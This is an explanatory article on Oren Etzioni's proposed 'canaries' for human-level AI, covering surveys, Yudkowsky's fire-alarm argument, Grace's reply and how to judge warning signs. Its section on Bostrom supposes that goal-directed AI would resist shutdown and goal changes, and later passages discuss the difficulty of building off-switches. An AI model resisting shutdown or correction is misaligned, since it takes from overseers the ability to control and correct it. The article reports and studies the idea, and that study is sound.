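# Proposed canaries for human-level AI and whether they were triggered

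## Etzioni's 2020 article and the argument it made

A canary is an event that someone names in advance as a sign that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is getting close. The term comes from coal miners, who carried caged canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before it harmed the men. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a skeptic about the dangers of AI, named four canaries: a program that sets up its own learning problems, a car that drives as well as a person, an AI doctor, and a machine that can hold a substantive conversation. Other skeptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher François Chollet, have offered tests, bets and dated predictions that can serve the same purpose.

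Human-level AI here means AI that matches people across nearly the whole range of intellectual tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Etzioni emphasized variety. In Scientific American's October 2016 interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that people can play the board game Go, cross the street and make a decent omelet, while researchers had so far built only "narrow savants". Superintelligence, a further step, is AI far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task.

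### The dispute over *Superintelligence*

Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) from its founding in 2014 until September 2022, according to the institute's *Oren Etzioni* page. AI2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen established. Etzioni's own research was largely about getting programs to extract facts from text. In 1994 he also co-wrote what became one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, according to a contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing under the heading *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*.

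The institute opened in the same year that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a superintelligent machine could cause human extinction. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, and by December the media were "buzzing" with the subject, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

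In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) had already set out the reasoning in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. Even without malice, a system has a reason to keep running, because it cannot pursue its goals once it stops. It also has a reason to prevent people from changing its goals, because it would then no longer pursue its present ones.

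Etzioni replied in December 2014 with an essay in the online magazine Backchannel. He wrote that the popular dystopian picture of AI is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared supposing that AI will start doing what it wants to supposing that a calculator will start making its own calculations. He added that software at the time could not pass fourth-grade science tests. These lines appear in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, where he was a professor.

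Three years later, Etzioni (2017) developed the distinction in a lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, using a two-by-two table of intelligence and autonomy. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is intelligent but has little autonomy, because it picks its moves but cannot decide to play another game. Computer viruses are unintelligent but do damage because they spread on their own. On this view, people fear autonomy rather than intelligence, and he told Ford (2019), in *The AI Paradox*, that a society can choose how much autonomy to grant.

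Bostrom and Etzioni disagreed less about intelligence than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both used the word "orthogonal", and both denied that intelligence brings desires with it. Bostrom's argument concerns systems that someone has already given a goal reaching into the future, and a calculator has no such goal. Etzioni's distinction therefore counters the film-plot worry that a machine will wake up and turn on its makers, but it counters Bostrom's worry only if people refrain from building systems that pursue goals on their own. In the lecture, Etzioni described a small case of the kind that worried Bostrom. He imagined telling an assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive and finding that it had obeyed by deleting a dataset that took years to assemble. He said that avoiding harm requires common sense, which no machine had.

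### The survey of 2016

The other half of Etzioni's early case was about timing. Bostrom's book drew on opinion surveys, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first appeared in 2014) reported the main one. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would match or beat the typical person at most human professions. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

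Etzioni suspected that the sample leaned toward enthusiasts. Walsh (2017) noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that, of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. So in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, members honored for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. The percentages come from AI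 Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, and the head counts are calculated from them.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows to get 92.5 percent, the share of respondents who put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries from now" if the form had offered it.

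Two months later the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that his survey had not asked about a threat to humanity, whereas Bostrom's had. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Russell had himself ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Bostrom also thought the median dates in his own survey were too early. Etzioni had drawn his headline from the answers to his survey by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell wrote that by this reasoning one should ignore climate change as well. They also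 quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, because a question about dates cannot show what experts think about danger. It is harder to tell whether the survey contradicted Bostrom's dates. Walsh found the two surveys difficult to compare, because Etzioni asked about superintelligence and offered four coarse answers, while Bostrom asked about ordinary professional competence at three probabilities. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2045 would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni himself blurred the distinction when he told Scientific American that he had asked the fellows about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense".

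The evidence for his complaint about the sample is mixed. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reports that the most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave the same three median dates as the whole group. This suggests that the conference attendees had not shifted the overall medians away from theirs, though a group of 29 people is too small to be a strong check. But when Walsh asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences the question about professions in early 2017, their median date for a 50 percent chance was 2061, about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's.

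In his published response of November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk on data. He told Scientific American that AI might well spell doom for the human race over a thousand years, and he told Carmichael that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a horizon of 50 or 100 years, but he rejected worrying about it now. He therefore needed a way to tell when it was time to worry, and a poll of colleagues was a weak one.

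### An earlier list

By the autumn of 2017, Etzioni had named two canaries for general AI. Asked in Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017) which threshold tasks would suggest that it was getting closer, he said one was a substantially better understanding of language than the voice assistants Siri and Alexa had. The other was AI programs "doing well on standardized tests", which his institute measured against the average fourth-grader or eighth-grader.

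At that point AI seemed unlikely to pass the tests soon. The institute had offered $50,000 for software that could take an eighth-grade science exam, and none of the more than 780 teams scored above 60 percent, even on just the multiple-choice part. Etzioni told Ford that on a full test his own group's systems earned "something like a D".

Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that the institute's own program, Aristo, scored 91.6 percent on eighth-grade questions it had not seen and more than 83 percent on twelfth-grade ones. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3 percent on the eighth-grade exam. Aristo combined eight solvers. Some searched for matching sentences and others reasoned over stored facts, but those built on new language models accounted for most of the gain. Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without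 diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. When the researchers added wrong answers chosen to fool it, its score fell by about 10 percent.

By its 2017 wording, this canary was partly met in 2019, when Aristo did very well on part of the test. Clark and colleagues called the result a milestone but did not claim that Aristo answered questions the way a person would. Five months later, Etzioni published a new list of canaries that did not include standardized tests.

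### The article of February 2020

"How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on February 20, 2020. Etzioni opens with Bostrom's book and *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, then sets their speculation aside for what he calls a more concrete, empirical question: what would alert people that superintelligence is around the corner? His answer is a fundamental new capability in an AI program. He treats the appearance of one as a canary collapsing, "an early warning of AI breakthroughs on the horizon".

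By this standard, Etzioni rejects both the Turing test and victories at games such as Go, poker and Quake III. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Etzioni thinks the full test comes too late, because a machine that passed would show that human-level AI had already arrived, and many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly. He considers game victories too weak as evidence of general ability. He credits AlphaGo's win to the DeepMind team, who framed the problem and designed the solution, while the machine only ran their algorithm. As evidence, he points out that carrying each success over to the next narrow task takes years of work. Even AlphaZero, a successor that learned world-class Go in a few hours, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

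The four canaries Etzioni accepts fall between these: the automatic formulation of learning problems, self-driving cars at human level, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive dialogue with Alexa on a rich topic. He describes them as inflection points for the field and the list as "illustrative rather than comprehensive".

### The "last mile" of learning

Etzioni discounts the games, and puts the formulation of learning problems first, because of how machine learning divides the work between people and computers. Machine learning is the method behind most of the AI of the past two decades. A program gets its behavior by fitting a statistical model to examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. In the 2017 lecture, Etzioni explained the process with pictures of animals. People first choose the categories, such as cats, dogs and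 flying animals. They collect examples, which the computer stores as lists of numbers, and label each one. An algorithm then looks for a model that connects the numbers to the labels, so that it can label the next picture by itself.

The standard formula for this kind of learning makes the division of labor visible. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the examples, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for their labels, $f_\theta$ for a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $L$ for a measure of error. The algorithm searches for

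$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

the setting of $\theta$ that makes the average error on the examples as small as possible. That search is what Etzioni calls the last mile. People choose everything else in the formula before it can start. At a conference in March 2018 he put their share at 99 percent, as MIT Technology Review reported. He gave no method for the figure, and it is best taken as emphasis.

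In his 2020 article, Etzioni compared machines that learn in this way to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents have caught and half digested. A person learning to drive, by contrast, starts with a motive (independence from her parents), turns it into a plan, identifies parallel parking as a weakness, notices that the angle was wrong this time, and takes in what the instructor says about the mirrors. He wrote that machines do not "even remotely" replicate these abilities.

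A reply soon appeared on LessWrong. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* prints the article in full with comments between its paragraphs, and at this point the critic asks, what about GPT-2? OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model, in 2019. A large language model is a neural network (a model with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers) that engineers train to predict text, and in later systems train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the critic's words, OpenAI "gave it pretty much the whole Internet and told it to start reading". Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the label for the words before it.

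The example weakens part of the claim. Hand-labeling was the most laborious item on Etzioni's list, and language models showed that a machine could learn a great deal without it. But people chose the goal, the text, the model and the measure of error, so they still formulated the problem. The critic conceded this, agreed that a machine that framed its own learning problems would be a real canary, and expected no such machine within ten years.

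### The premises

The article is short and conversational, and readers have to piece its argument together from several paragraphs.

1. Human-level AI is far off. Researchers are "decades away" from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child.
2. Signs will come first. Before human-level AI arrives, at least one canary will collapse.
3. Once a canary collapses, there will be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and to identify red lines that AI must not cross.
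4. Therefore concern about superintelligence before any canary has collapsed is a distraction from present problems, such as the effect of AI on employment and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring.

Etzioni's fourth step is to cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni writes that Ng is "entirely correct" until the canaries start dying.

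Etzioni uses the living canaries both as an alarm for the future and as the main evidence for premise 1, since he says that his catalogue shows how far away human-level AI is. He calls the list illustrative, which protects premise 2 from the objection that he forgot something. But this also means that human-level AI could come by a route that no named sign covers, and a reader who watched only the four would get no warning.

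The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which concerns the lead time between a sign being met and the arrival of human-level AI. The article gives no figure for this lead time and no argument that it will be long. The premise is also stronger than it may look, because Etzioni writes of "a canary" in the singular, so the lead time begins with the first collapse. How much time is ample depends on how hard the preparation is. In the 2017 lecture, Etzioni had called for an "impregnable" off-switch on every AI system, as though this were ordinary engineering. If Bostrom is right that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, building the switch is a research problem of unknown length. The LessWrong critic called the plan naive for this reason, and doubted that a sign could both show human-level AI to be near and leave ample time before it.

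### Pascal's wager

Etzioni anticipated the objection that even a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to prepare now. He attributes to Bostrom and others the view that people must plan for very unlikely but very grave events as though they were inevitable, and he compares it to the wager of the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. Pascal held that it is rational to live as if the Christian God exists, because the alternative risks everlasting hell. If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Etzioni's reply, an old and good one, is that one can equally imagine an anti-Christian God who promises hell for every Christian act. That possibility also has a tiny probability and an infinite loss, so the same reasoning supports opposite ways of life and gives no reason to choose either.

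The reply on LessWrong accepts the logic but denies that it applies. The critic writes that the chance of human-level AI coming soon may be small, but it is much higher than the chance of a car accident today or of one's house burning down, and people buckle their seatbelts and buy insurance without appealing to infinity. A precaution is worth taking when $pC > k$, where $p$ is the probability of the loss, $C$ is its finite size and $k$ is the burden of the precaution. The possibility of an anti-Christian God does not affect that inequality. The critic adds that the case for starting early does not depend on human-level AI arriving early, since the preparation might take many years.

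The surveys that Etzioni had argued over in 2016 suggest that the risk is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's wager. The AI researchers in Walsh's survey, a more cautious group than Bostrom's, gave a median date of 2035 for a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human professions. More than half of Bostrom's most-cited respondents put the chance of a bad outcome, given such machines, at 15 percent or more. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.5 percent by 2035. This estimate is crude, because the figures come from different people and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. The experts may also be mistaken. But Pascal's wager is a problem for probabilities so small that only an infinite stake can make them matter, and 1.5 percent is well above the probability of harms people ordinarily insure against.

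## What makes an event a useful warning, and the case against waiting for one

Someone who accepts that a 1.5 percent risk deserves preparation still has to decide when to start. Etzioni proposed waiting for a canary. This makes sense only if the warning event is much more likely when human-level AI is near than when it is not, because otherwise it would be weak evidence. The event must also come early enough for people to act. The collapse of a miner's canary met both conditions, but an event in AI research can easily meet only one.

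### How far a sign should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the first property a number. Suppose a person puts the chance that human-level AI is near, meaning within ten years, at 10 percent. Suppose also that a certain sign would have appeared by now with probability 0.9 if human-level AI is near and 0.3 if it is not. The figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. If the sign has appeared, the chance that human-level AI is near becomes

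$$\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.3\times 0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.36}=25\%.$$

If it has not appeared, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1+0.7\times 0.9}=\frac{0.01}{0.64}\approx 1.6\%.$$

Even after the sign appears, human-level AI within ten years is still unlikely. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. This turns the starting odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. From a starting probability of 10 percent, only a sign with a ratio above 9 would make human-level AI within ten years more likely than not.

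| Kind of sign | Probability if near | Probability if not near | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Few false alarms | 0.9 | 0.03 | 77% | 1.1% |
| Human-level AI may well come without it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% | 7.4% |
| Engineers can reach it by a shortcut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 5.3% |

Etzioni treats canaries that have not been triggered as evidence that human-level AI is far off, but the third row shows how weak such evidence can be. If a warning sign has only an even chance of appearing before human-level AI, its absence hardly lowers the estimated chance that human-level AI is near.

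The two results in each row, weighted by how likely each is, must also average to the original probability. In the example, the sign has an overall probability of 0.36, and 0.36 × 25% plus 0.64 × 1.6% is about 10%, the original probability. Anyone who is reassured when a sign is absent must therefore be somewhat alarmed when it appears.

Even a perfectly reliable sign is less useful if it comes late. Suppose an event always happens exactly two years before human-level AI and never at any other time. If human-level AI is coming within ten years and every date in that period is equally likely, there is an 80 percent chance that the event still lies ahead. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years would therefore lower that estimate only to 8.2 percent because the event has not happened yet. If it did happen, it would show that human-level AI was two years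 away, which would be three years too late to start designing a reliable off-switch that takes five years to design.

Adding more canaries helps less when the same advance can trigger several of them. Two signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would together raise the probability that human-level AI is near from 10 percent to 50 percent, but only if they are independent once one knows whether it is near. A single advance in language models could improve both conversation and AI doctors, and the second sign would then add little to the first.

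### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known argument against waiting predates Etzioni's article. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI safety, made it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people hide their worry for fear of looking foolish, and when they glance at the others, who are hiding theirs too, they see calm faces.

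Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm breaks this deadlock even though it is weak evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke from under a door is a better sign. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that there will be many signs of approaching human-level AI but no such alarm. Any sign short of human-level AI itself will be open to dispute, and people who wait for shared permission to worry will still be waiting when it arrives. On this view, a canary could have an excellent likelihood ratio and still fail as a warning, because people would not agree that it had been triggered.

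Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can judge how far away human-level AI is. He recounts that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that experts who cannot see how to do something will say it is fifty years away whether the true figure is fifty or two. If he is right, such a statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence about the date. He adds that the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most experts judge by what they know themselves and by how hard present tools are to work with. He estimates that one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier.

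The stories about Wright and Fermi are weak evidence by themselves, since Yudkowsky chose cases in which the experts were wrong. He grants that other people said "fifty years" and were right, but maintains that the situation looked the same to them. A reader's comment under the essay gives a model in which this would be true. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Likewise, if a breakthrough has the same probability $p$ every year, the expected wait is always $1/p$ years, however long people have already waited. No canary is possible in that case, because a canary requires progress that builds up through visible steps. Etzioni's article assumes such progress, but Yudkowsky doubts it.

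Yudkowsky's most quoted evidence comes from a conference panel where most of the prominent AI researchers on stage agreed that human-level AI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies. One was a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a person resolves by common sense. Programs were getting 50 to 60 percent of the schemas right, and the panelist was confident that scores would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Within months, researchers had reached about 70 percent.

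Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had no model of progress behind their talk of decades, because someone who can rule things out for ten years should easily be able to rule out lesser things for two. But there are other explanations for their silence. Answering meant risking their reputations in front of an audience, and Yudkowsky notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present and could have set his company to work on anything they named. The Winograd prediction had not failed by the time Yudkowsky wrote, either. The anecdote shows that experts were much less sure about particular feats than about the general outlook, which is a milder conclusion than his.

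Etzioni did name feats, but he gave no dates and did not say how much warning the feats would give. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested that anyone who names an alarm should also say how much warning it would give.

### An outbreak as a canary

The LessWrong reply to Etzioni cites Yudkowsky, but its main argument is simply that preparation should start before any of the canaries dies. The critic otherwise accepts most of them as real signs. In the reply, published as COVID-19 was spreading rapidly, the critic parodies Etzioni's reasoning by applying it to epidemics. By that reasoning, nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, but a local outbreak will surely come first, so there is no need to fund the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, until an outbreak is spreading fast.

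The example works because a fast-growing outbreak is very good evidence that a pandemic may follow, but comes too late to train epidemiologists or build laboratories. The comparison with AI is weaker in another respect, because health agencies have seen epidemics before and know what to buy. Etzioni could argue that in 2020 nobody knew how to prepare for a machine they couldn't describe.

Yudkowsky had already answered that objection in 2017. He pointed to three published research agendas and wrote that people who can think of nothing useful to do should be alarmed by that. In an example he took from Stuart Russell, astronomers spot an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it at once, and anyone who proposed waiting would need a schedule showing which work could safely start later. A comment under the LessWrong reply describes a task that cannot start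 late. Researchers are following several paths toward human-level AI, and finding out which leads to the safest design is useful only long before any of them succeeds.

### Grace's answer to Yudkowsky

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger. But Grace (2021) denies that they need an alarm, or that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily when a person in a vest told them to go.

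In her view, groups usually escape danger gradually. One person mentions a smell, another agrees, a third gets up to look, and concern grows or fades with what they find. She thinks people have responded to larger dangers in the same way. A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from different organisms, and their concern grew and led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists objected to the end. Small groups had been investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences reported on it in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals that cause it.

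Grace's evidence is no stronger than Yudkowsky's. She cites a few films, some Twitter posts and historical cases she says she knows a little about. Her logical point is better. Even if no alarm is coming, it does not follow that people should act now as though one had sounded. She advises them to read the evidence as it comes in and correct for their wish to look calm. This works only if the evidence changes noticeably before human-level AI arrives. Grace expects that it will, but Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very shortly before the arrival.

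She also observes that fire alarms are man-made. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what people should do when they hear it. She suggests that some people treat AI risk similarly, choosing a future event as their cue to act so that they don't gradually get used to the danger. Etzioni's canaries are only half of such an alarm, because he named the events but no government or company had committed to doing anything when one occurred.

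### A method for choosing canaries

Etzioni chose his canaries by his own judgment. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, took the term from his article. Their paper *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) proposed a systematic way to find canaries, and *Artificial Canaries* (2021) developed the method, which has three steps.

1. Interview experts about what machines lack. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking directly for milestones on the way to human-level AI, because nobody is trained to answer that. Researchers do know the limits of the methods they use every day. The two authors drew on interviews with 25 people, 14 of them in machine learning or AI and the rest in fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and animal cognition. One question was what deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do. Each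 limitation then became a milestone, which gave more than thirty, from grammar to causal reasoning.
2. Map which milestones depend on which. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. On the authors' map, forming abstract concepts helps a system to account for things it cannot observe, and that in turn helps it to reason about causes.
3. Pick the milestones that underpin many others. These have many outgoing arrows, or they are bottlenecks that every route to some important ability has to pass through.

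The method produced three candidates. One is the ability to separate an input into parts and attach symbols to them, which Cremer and Whittlestone thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and forming concepts. The other two are a flexible memory and the ability to recognize things not directly visible in a scene, such as number or intention. Cremer and Whittlestone called these results preliminary because they had drawn the map themselves, while their method requires a varied group of experts to draw it together.

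By this standard, a self-driving car is a poor canary because it depends on many abilities and leads to few others. The same is largely true of an AI doctor. Either could still be a sign of broader ability. If driving as well as a person required a broad understanding of the world, a machine that drove that well would have to have that understanding. The inference fails if engineers find a narrower way to do it. Of Etzioni's four canaries, the automatic formulation of learning problems fits the method best, since a machine that could do it might go on to learn much else, and two of the milestones from the interviews, self-directed learning and choosing a measure of success, are parts of it.

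Milestones chosen in this way can be hard to verify. Anyone can see whether a car has a driver, but only specialists could judge whether a network attaches symbols to its representations, and they might well disagree. These milestones may also give less warning, because the more abilities a milestone unlocks, the faster progress may be once a system reaches it. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress, and they propose adding time estimates to future maps.

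### What researchers' forecasts reveal

If AI researchers regarded particular feats as steps toward human-level AI, those who expected the feats early should also have expected human-level AI early. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) checked this with a survey, run mainly in late 2019, that asked each of 296 researchers to forecast dates for human-level AI and for three milestones from a list that included writing a bestselling novel. It found no statistically significant correlation between the two kinds of forecast, though with about 37 answers per milestone, it could have missed a modest one.

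A comparison over time supports the same conclusion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers about many of the same milestones. By 2019, researchers expected 13 of 18 milestones to arrive earlier, some of them by decades. The date by which they gave an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller a 50 percent chance moved from 2059 to 2034. Their date for human-level AI moved from 2058 to 2060, although the 2019 survey used a less demanding definition. The respondents evidently did not treat these milestones as canaries. That does not show they were right, because the forecasts for human-level AI were themselves unstable. In 2016, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but their answer was 122 years when the question was about automating every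 occupation, which is nearly the same thing.

Yudkowsky thought that gap showed the respondents had no real estimate. A commenter on his essay suggested a less damning explanation. The survey had first asked the second group when several particular jobs would be automated, and people who have just said that one job is decades from automation will tend to give an even later date for all jobs.

The surveys also show how suddenly a milestone can arrive. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a program an even chance of beating a human benchmark on Atari video games by late 2033. Those surveyed in 2019 moved the date to 2024. In March 2020, about half a year after the second survey, DeepMind announced a program that had done it. But the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two, so the researchers were not underestimating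 AI in general.

### Tests as targets, and moving goalposts

Publishing a canary can make it less informative. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A test score can rise because the ability it stands for has grown or because somebody has found a way to score well without that ability. Researchers competing on a test look for both ways to raise the score. A high score without the ability therefore becomes more likely, and the test becomes more like the one in the last row of the table above, where success raises a 10 percent estimate to only 11 percent.

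A commenter on the LessWrong reply applies this to Winograd schemas, which Etzioni had tried on Alexa. The schemas have a rigid format and cover a narrow range of problems, so a program can be tuned to them. The commenter would be more impressed by a machine that could handle an expert who knew the schemas and invented new traps during the conversation. Aristo scored lower on questions with trick answers, which was a mild case of the same problem.

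Critics often accuse skeptics who discount a success on such grounds of moving the goalposts, and complain that people stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it. Yudkowsky, who is not a skeptic, defends them because nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines can do will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a success is evidence about the task as well as about AI. Some people had expected that a computer would need real progress toward general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were hard to apply to anything else, they learned mostly that chess did not require such progress. Yudkowsky interpreted AlphaGo's success differently, because DeepMind had applied fairly general techniques to Go.

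The defense is sound, but it only justifies discounting a success because of how the machine achieved it. It does not cover someone who would have dismissed the success however it came about. For that person, the success was equally likely whether or not human-level AI was near, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and its absence was never a reason for calm. Etzioni and the other skeptics cited what machines could not do as evidence that human-level AI was far away, so they cannot consistently treat every later success as uninformative. The simplest way to guard against this is to write down in advance which shortcuts would disqualify a success.

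### Letter, purpose and the three verdicts

These difficulties make it necessary to judge a sign's letter separately from its purpose. The letter is the condition as its author wrote it. The purpose is what the author expected meeting the condition to show, which for a canary is that human-level AI is getting close. Deep Blue met the letter of the chess prediction but did not fulfill the prediction's purpose.

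A canary can also fail to trigger when the ability it was supposed to reveal already exists. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about Etzioni's article, Englander (2020) noted that developers might have the capabilities for self-driving cars or AI doctors and still be unable to deploy them because of safety concerns.

We judge each sign by its condition as originally written. A sign is met if AI systems have done everything the condition requires. It is partly met if they have done a substantial part of it, or have done all of it but only in narrower circumstances than the author described. Otherwise, it is not met. Requirements that an author adds after a success do not change the verdict, though they may be good reasons to doubt that the sign served its purpose.

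Vague wording still leaves room for argument. Etzioni's second canary is triggered when cars reach "human-level driving", but he does not specify which drivers, roads or weather. His fourth requires "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", but he sets no length, judge or passing score. To judge either fairly, an assessor has to state which reading they adopt and whether a stricter one would change the verdict.

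## First sign: AI that sets up its own learning problems

Etzioni's article describes the first canary, the automatic formulation of learning problems, in a single sentence and adds that it did not seem close to being triggered. He was more specific that October in *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (Stanford HAI, 2020), an interview with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. A program would trigger the canary if it decided what to learn, labeled the data and formulated the loss function. Etzioni said this was probably the most interesting canary on his list, and Etchemendy thought it was the best.

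The loss function, $L$ in the earlier formula for machine learning, measures error. Whoever writes it decides which mistakes matter. Suppose a program examines scans for tumors, and its designer counts a missed tumor as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of a tumor is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ without an alarm and $1-p$ with one. The program should therefore raise the alarm when $10p > 1-p$, which means when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If both mistakes counted equally, the threshold would be 50 percent. The two programs would treat many patients differently, even with the same scans and labels.

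The learner driver in Etzioni's article sets up her own learning problem, whereas engineers had to set one up for a machine. Her progress has five steps, and by 2026 agents had taken over much of the work in four of them. An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a programming environment.

| Step | The learner driver | Machine learning in 2020 | Machine learning in 2026 |
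|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Wants to be independent of her parents | People | People |
| Plan | Takes driver's ed and practices on weekends | People | Agents, once people have set the goal |
| Specific targets | Works on parallel parking | People | Agents choose what to try next, and people choose the final test |
| Data and labels | Notices that the angle was wrong this time | People, except where the next word of a text serves as the label | Agents |
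| Feedback | Takes in what the instructor says about the mirrors | People read the results and changed the setup | Agents read the results and change the setup |

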